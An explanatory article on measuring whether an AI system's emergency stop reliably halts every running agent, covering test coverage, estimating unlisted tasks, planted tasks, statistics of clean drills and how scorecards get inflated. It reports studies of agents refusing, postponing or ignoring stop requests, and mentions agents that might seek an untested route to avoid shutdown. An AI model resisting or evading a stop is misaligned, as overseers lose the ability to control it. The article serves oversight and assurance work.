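The evidence that testing small combinations of conditions is usually enough comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its researchers reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls and found 109 flaws described in enough detail to identify their triggers. Tests of all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of those flaws. The most complicated flaw needed four conditions at once, including that 31 days had passed and that the battery was in a particular state. In early versions of the Mozilla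 browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. The institute recommends going beyond pairs and describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

In the developer's example, four-way coverage means testing all 24 combinations. A sensible approach is to cover the pairs with live stops and run all 24 on an isolated copy.

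AI agents already provide an example of a bad pair, in this case a model and a wording. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on recorded sessions of real developers and found that they refused, postponed or carried on after 1.4% of stop requests. Qwen 3.8 27B did so after 6.1% of requests. The bluntest request, a plain instruction to stop now, had a rate of 2.7% across all models, but 18.2% when Qwen received it. A company that tested Qwen only with a message that its task had been cancelled could have missed this, because that wording had the lowest rate, 0.3% across the models.

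The interaction rule may be too optimistic for emergencies. It is based on flaws that appeared in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to cause them. An intruder, or an agent working to avoid a shutdown, could look for a combination that nobody had tested. The rule also applies only to conditions on the list. Operators of boiling water reactors could have tested every pair of conditions on their list without ever testing low air pressure.

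Records of real incidents can improve the list. The 2023 paper also defines the difference between two sets of data as the share of combinations in one that never occur in the other. If last year's real alarms included 20 pairs of conditions and five of them had never occurred in a drill, the difference is 25%, and those five pairs belong in the next drills.

Combinations that can't occur should be excluded from the denominator. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints reduce 36 possible test cases to 34. If the developer's usual decision-maker never works at night, the pair of that person and night should also be excluded, which leaves 29 pairs and means rearranging the drills.

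### Counting tasks that nobody has listed

Task coverage is easy to calculate from a complete list of running tasks, but a company can't list tasks it doesn't know about, such as the tasks of the model version that OpenAI overlooked in July.

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) traces the method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

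It works for running tasks if a company searches for them in two different ways. Suppose that one team goes through the cloud providers' bills and finds 900 tasks, while another goes through the login service's records and finds 800, and that 720 tasks are on both lists. The first team found 720 of the second team's 800, or 90%, so its 900 tasks are probably about 90% of the total. In general, if the searches find M and C tasks with R in common:

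estimated total = M × C / R = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two teams saw 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different tasks between them, so they both missed about 20 of the estimated 1,000. Chance alone could put that estimate off by about ten either way.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a task missed by one search is no more likely than other tasks to be missed by the second. It also assumes that each search is equally likely to find any task. Small scripts could easily break both assumptions. Suppose there are 1,200 tasks, of which 800 are ordinary agents that each search finds 95% of the time and 400 are leftover scripts that each search finds 30% of the time. On average, each search finds 880 tasks, and 758 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 1,022, again with about 20 unseen, but the searches actually miss 198 tasks, 196 of them scripts.

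When both searches tend to miss the same kind of task, the estimate is too low, which is the dangerous error for a shutdown. The estimate also leaves out any task that neither search could find, such as a script on a customer's own computer. The estimate is too high if the searches look in different places, or if staff fail to recognise that two differently named entries are the same task, because both make the overlap too small.

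Applying the formula to each kind of task separately can help. In the example, doing so gives exactly 800 agents and 400 scripts. The method works only if staff can tell the kinds apart and the searches find at least some of each.

A third search can help by showing whether the first two tend to find the same things. Zander, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Estimating IPv4 Address Space Usage with Capture-Recapture*, used this idea to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. They sent test messages to the whole allocated address space, and 524 million addresses replied. Adding other records, such as Wikipedia edits and logs from an online gaming platform, raised the count to 714 million. Their statistical model, which allowed for sources that overlap more or less than they would by chance, put the total at 950 to 1,090 million. They thought even this was probably low, because all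 of their sources missed nearly all devices of some kinds, such as printers and private servers.

An early attempt to measure the web went wrong in the same way. According to Paris and colleagues, researchers in 1998 estimated the number of pages from the overlap between six search engines, and warned that the result was a lower bound. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed some pages to be harder to find than others gave about 2.5 times as many.

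Tasks also start and finish between searches, which shrinks the overlap. Paris and colleagues corrected for similar turnover in their archive of German university websites by comparing 15 collections made about half a year apart. The overlap fell steadily as the gap between collections grew, so they extended the line back to a gap of zero, where nothing would have changed. They estimated that each collection had captured about 46% of the pages it could have reached. A company could do the same with hourly searches. If 72% of the tasks found now turn up again after one hour and 57.6% after two, then 80% of tasks are still running an hour later, and each search finds about 72/80, or 90%, of the running tasks.

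But that method repeats the same search. A search of login records will miss the same scripts every hour, which makes the overlap too large and the search seem more complete than it is. For a shutdown, a second search of a different kind is more useful than many repeats of the first.

### Planting tasks and counting the survivors

Seeding lets an auditor measure task coverage without estimating how many tasks exist. The auditor hides 50 harmless marked tasks among the real ones, the company tries to stop everything, and the auditor counts the marked tasks still running. If 48 of the 50 stop, the best estimate of task coverage is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 99.5%.

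In a system of 60,000 tasks, that interval means between about 300 and 8,200 survivors. Two survivors are enough to fail a test that allows none, but the interval helps the company decide what to do next. Staff might track down 300 survivors by hand, whereas 8,200 would mean the stop itself needs repair. Planting 500 tasks and seeing 480 stop would narrow the interval to between about 94% and 97.5%.

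Seeding can also measure how complete a search is. If a search finds 45 of the 50 planted tasks and 900 real ones, it probably finds about 90% of the real tasks, which again puts their total at about 1,000.

The planted tasks have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult. A team that plants its own will tend to plant ordinary agents in ordinary places, which are the easiest tasks to stop. The auditor should include scheduled jobs, scripts started by agents, and agents that have lost contact with the orchestrator. The stop command must not be able to read the mark, or it could stop the marked tasks and miss everything else. Dividing the 50 among five kinds leaves only ten of each, so even if all ten planted scheduled jobs stop, as many as 26% of the real ones could survive. AI agents might also try to avoid being stopped, which harmless planted tasks won't do.

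Software engineers have used both methods to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Seeding is usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed in the early 1970s that testers plant known bugs and see what share of them a test finds. Capture–recapture came to software later, for inspections in which several people look for faults in the same code or design document. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the faults that nobody found, which was meant to help decide whether the document needed another inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's first use in inspections to 1992, and *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing it over from animal counts.

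*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Relying on two searches is therefore risky, though they can still be useful. An estimate of 20 missing tasks is a good reason to search again even if the true number is 200, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that nothing is left.

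### What a run of clean drills proves

If all 50 planted tasks stop, the lower limit on coverage is still only about 94%. The same calculation applies to a stop that has worked every time it was tried.

Suppose that the stop fails with probability p at each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

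upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 12 monthly drills without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, so a year of perfect results is compatible with a stop that fails more than one time in five. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 years of monthly drills.

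The bound is the worst case that the evidence still allows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a formula for a best guess in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no idea how likely success is and then sees n successes in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). They apply the formula to software development methods with a good record, but it works for drills too.

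| Clean tests | Highest failure probability still plausible | Best guess for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 12 | 22% | 7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Studies that find no failures can look more certain than they are. In one set of tests by Biyani and colleagues, where there was no signature to check, Grok 4.6 complied with all 300 stop requests, spread over 50 software repairs. They report a non-compliance rate of 0%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 0%. The interval has no width because they calculated it by repeatedly drawing samples from their own results, which contained no failures. If each of the 50 tasks counts as one independent test, the true rate could be as high as 5.8%. That upper limit would fall to 1% if all 300 requests were independent, but requests made at different points in the same task probably aren't.

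*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers it reasonable to assume that tests are independent when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. But twelve monthly drills, always held on the first Tuesday with the same team and the same load, are closer to one drill repeated twelve times. If only three of them differed in any way that mattered, the bound is 63% rather than 22%.

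*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that more successes can reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor with little other evidence is justified in having. A very long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that each test nearly repeats the last, so that one success makes the next inevitable. If the assessor can't rule out the second explanation, it becomes more plausible as identical results accumulate. The remedy is to gather evidence about the design before the drills start, and to vary the drills.

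Repairs and releases also weaken the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired software has to come largely from tests done since. If the fifth of 12 monthly drills fails and engineers fix the cause, the developer has seven clean drills since the repair, which are consistent with a failure probability of up to 35%. If the developer makes ten releases a day, each drill also tests slightly different software. The 22% then bounds the average failure probability over the year, and the current probability could be higher.

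### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

The testing time needed becomes impractical when people demand extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that runs continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. If it has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

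Butler and Finelli reach a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the average wait for a single failure in testing would be 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but they thought the cost rarely allowed more than ten copies.

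Butler and Finelli also note that a system that acts rarely can be tested much faster than it is used, an exception that fits emergency stops better than flight controls. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. They warn that few slow systems can be tested that quickly, and a full AI shutdown certainly can't. But a guarantee much weaker than a billion to one would still improve on an untested kill switch. If each stop on an isolated copy took five minutes and restoring the copy took an hour, the 299 clean tests needed for a 1% bound would take about two weeks.

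Two weeks of tests on a copy would still leave the developer unsure whether the results hold for the real system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, note that cheap computing has made very long runs of simulated tests feasible. The limit is then how far anyone can trust the equipment that runs the tests and the program that judges the results. If there is a 5% chance that the copy differs from the real system in a way that breaks the stop, no number of tests on the copy can justify more than 95% confidence that the stop works on the real system.

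They also reject a common reading of their 1993 paper, that testing can never support a claim that the failure probability is below some fixed number such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the system's owner can pay for.

### Adding evidence about the design

A developer has evidence about its emergency stop beyond the number of drills passed. Engineers may have kept the stop program very short, given it a separate login, and checked its logic mathematically. Critics of relying only on tests argue that this evidence should count too, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with test results. The assessor starts with a belief, based on the design, about how likely the stop is to fail, and updates that belief after each test.

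The answer depends on the starting belief, which engineers rarely have enough evidence to specify completely. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids part of this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, then considers every complete belief that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the worst answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops the method in general. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to self-driving cars and gives an example of a partial statement, 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

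Suppose the developer's engineers can justify that statement for each use of the stop, and the developer wants to claim that the stop fails less than 10% of the time. In the worst case, the stop has an 80% chance of failing exactly one time in 1,000, and a 20% chance of being just bad enough to make the claim false. After n clean drills, the confidence in the claim is:

0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.9^n)

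After 12 clean drills this is 93%, compared with 72% from the drills alone. To reach 95%, the developer needs 15 clean drills instead of 29. To claim less than 1%, it needs 173 clean drills instead of 299.

The reduction in drills is useful but modest, and it depends heavily on the 80%. If the engineers can justify only 50%, the developer needs 29 clean drills for the 10% claim, the same number as with no design evidence. A good development process followed by a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993.

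In their 2011 paper they also doubt starting figures like the 80%, because nobody had collected much hard evidence on how well recommended practices work, or on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They argue that good practice mainly supports a claim that the software has no faults at all, rather than a claim about how often it fails. A claim of no faults is more believable for a few lines of code that cut the power to a rack of machines than for a program that has to find and stop 60,000 agents at three providers. The developer can therefore rely on design evidence mostly for the simple backup, and on tests for the rest.

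### A scorecard and how to inflate it

The developer could report these measures to a regulator or a hospital in a short scorecard. The table shows what it might report about a year after its full stop, with a careful entry beside one that makes the same stop look better. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Careful entry | Inflated entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reached | 58,800 of an estimated 60,000 (98%) | 58,800 of 58,800 registered tasks (100%) |
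| Command paths used | 4 of 12 (33%) | All three providers (100%) |
| Faults tried | 9 of 60 listed (15%) | 9 of 9 planned (100%) |
| Conditions tried | 18 of 30 pairs (60%) | 9 of 9 settings (100%) |
| Stop time | Median 40 seconds, last task 31 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Residual activity | Two tasks within 31 days | None after one hour |
| Age of last test | Full stop 14 months, one region three weeks | Three weeks |
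| Changes since | 4,250 releases and a new login service | No major changes |

No entry in the right-hand column is strictly false, except perhaps "no major changes", and a company could fill it in without meaning to deceive anyone. Each inflated coverage figure comes from choosing a smaller denominator. Both stop-time figures are necessary because the median doesn't show how long the slowest half of the tasks took to stop, and a harmful agent may be among them.

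The last two rows need to be read together. If each release has a 0.1% chance of breaking the stop, as assumed earlier, it is almost 99% likely that at least one of the 4,250 releases broke it. The one-region test three weeks ago may have caught most such faults, but not those in the parts that only a full stop uses. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends checking again whenever the relevant configuration changes, and reusing earlier evidence for whatever has stayed the same. It describes how to decide which evidence remains valid as an unsolved problem. In the meantime, the developer could list the changes to the stop and to the services it depends on, and treat any test older than the latest change as out of date.

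Other tricks wouldn't show up in the table. A developer could declare an awkward combination of conditions impossible, which removes it from the denominator. It could plant only tasks that are easy to stop, or run a dozen drills in the same easy conditions. It could also cancel a drill at the first sign of trouble and record it as a technical problem. If it starts 15 drills, cancels three and reports 12 clean results, the upper bound on the failure probability is 22% based on the reported results. If the three cancelled drills were failures, the bound is about 44%.

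Auditors can make most of this harder by fixing the denominators before the test, choosing the planted tasks themselves and counting every drill that starts. They could still lose the benefit by combining the four coverages into one score. The careful entries average about 52%, and the developer could raise that to 67% by trying 36 more of the 60 faults on an isolated copy, without using the automatic trigger.
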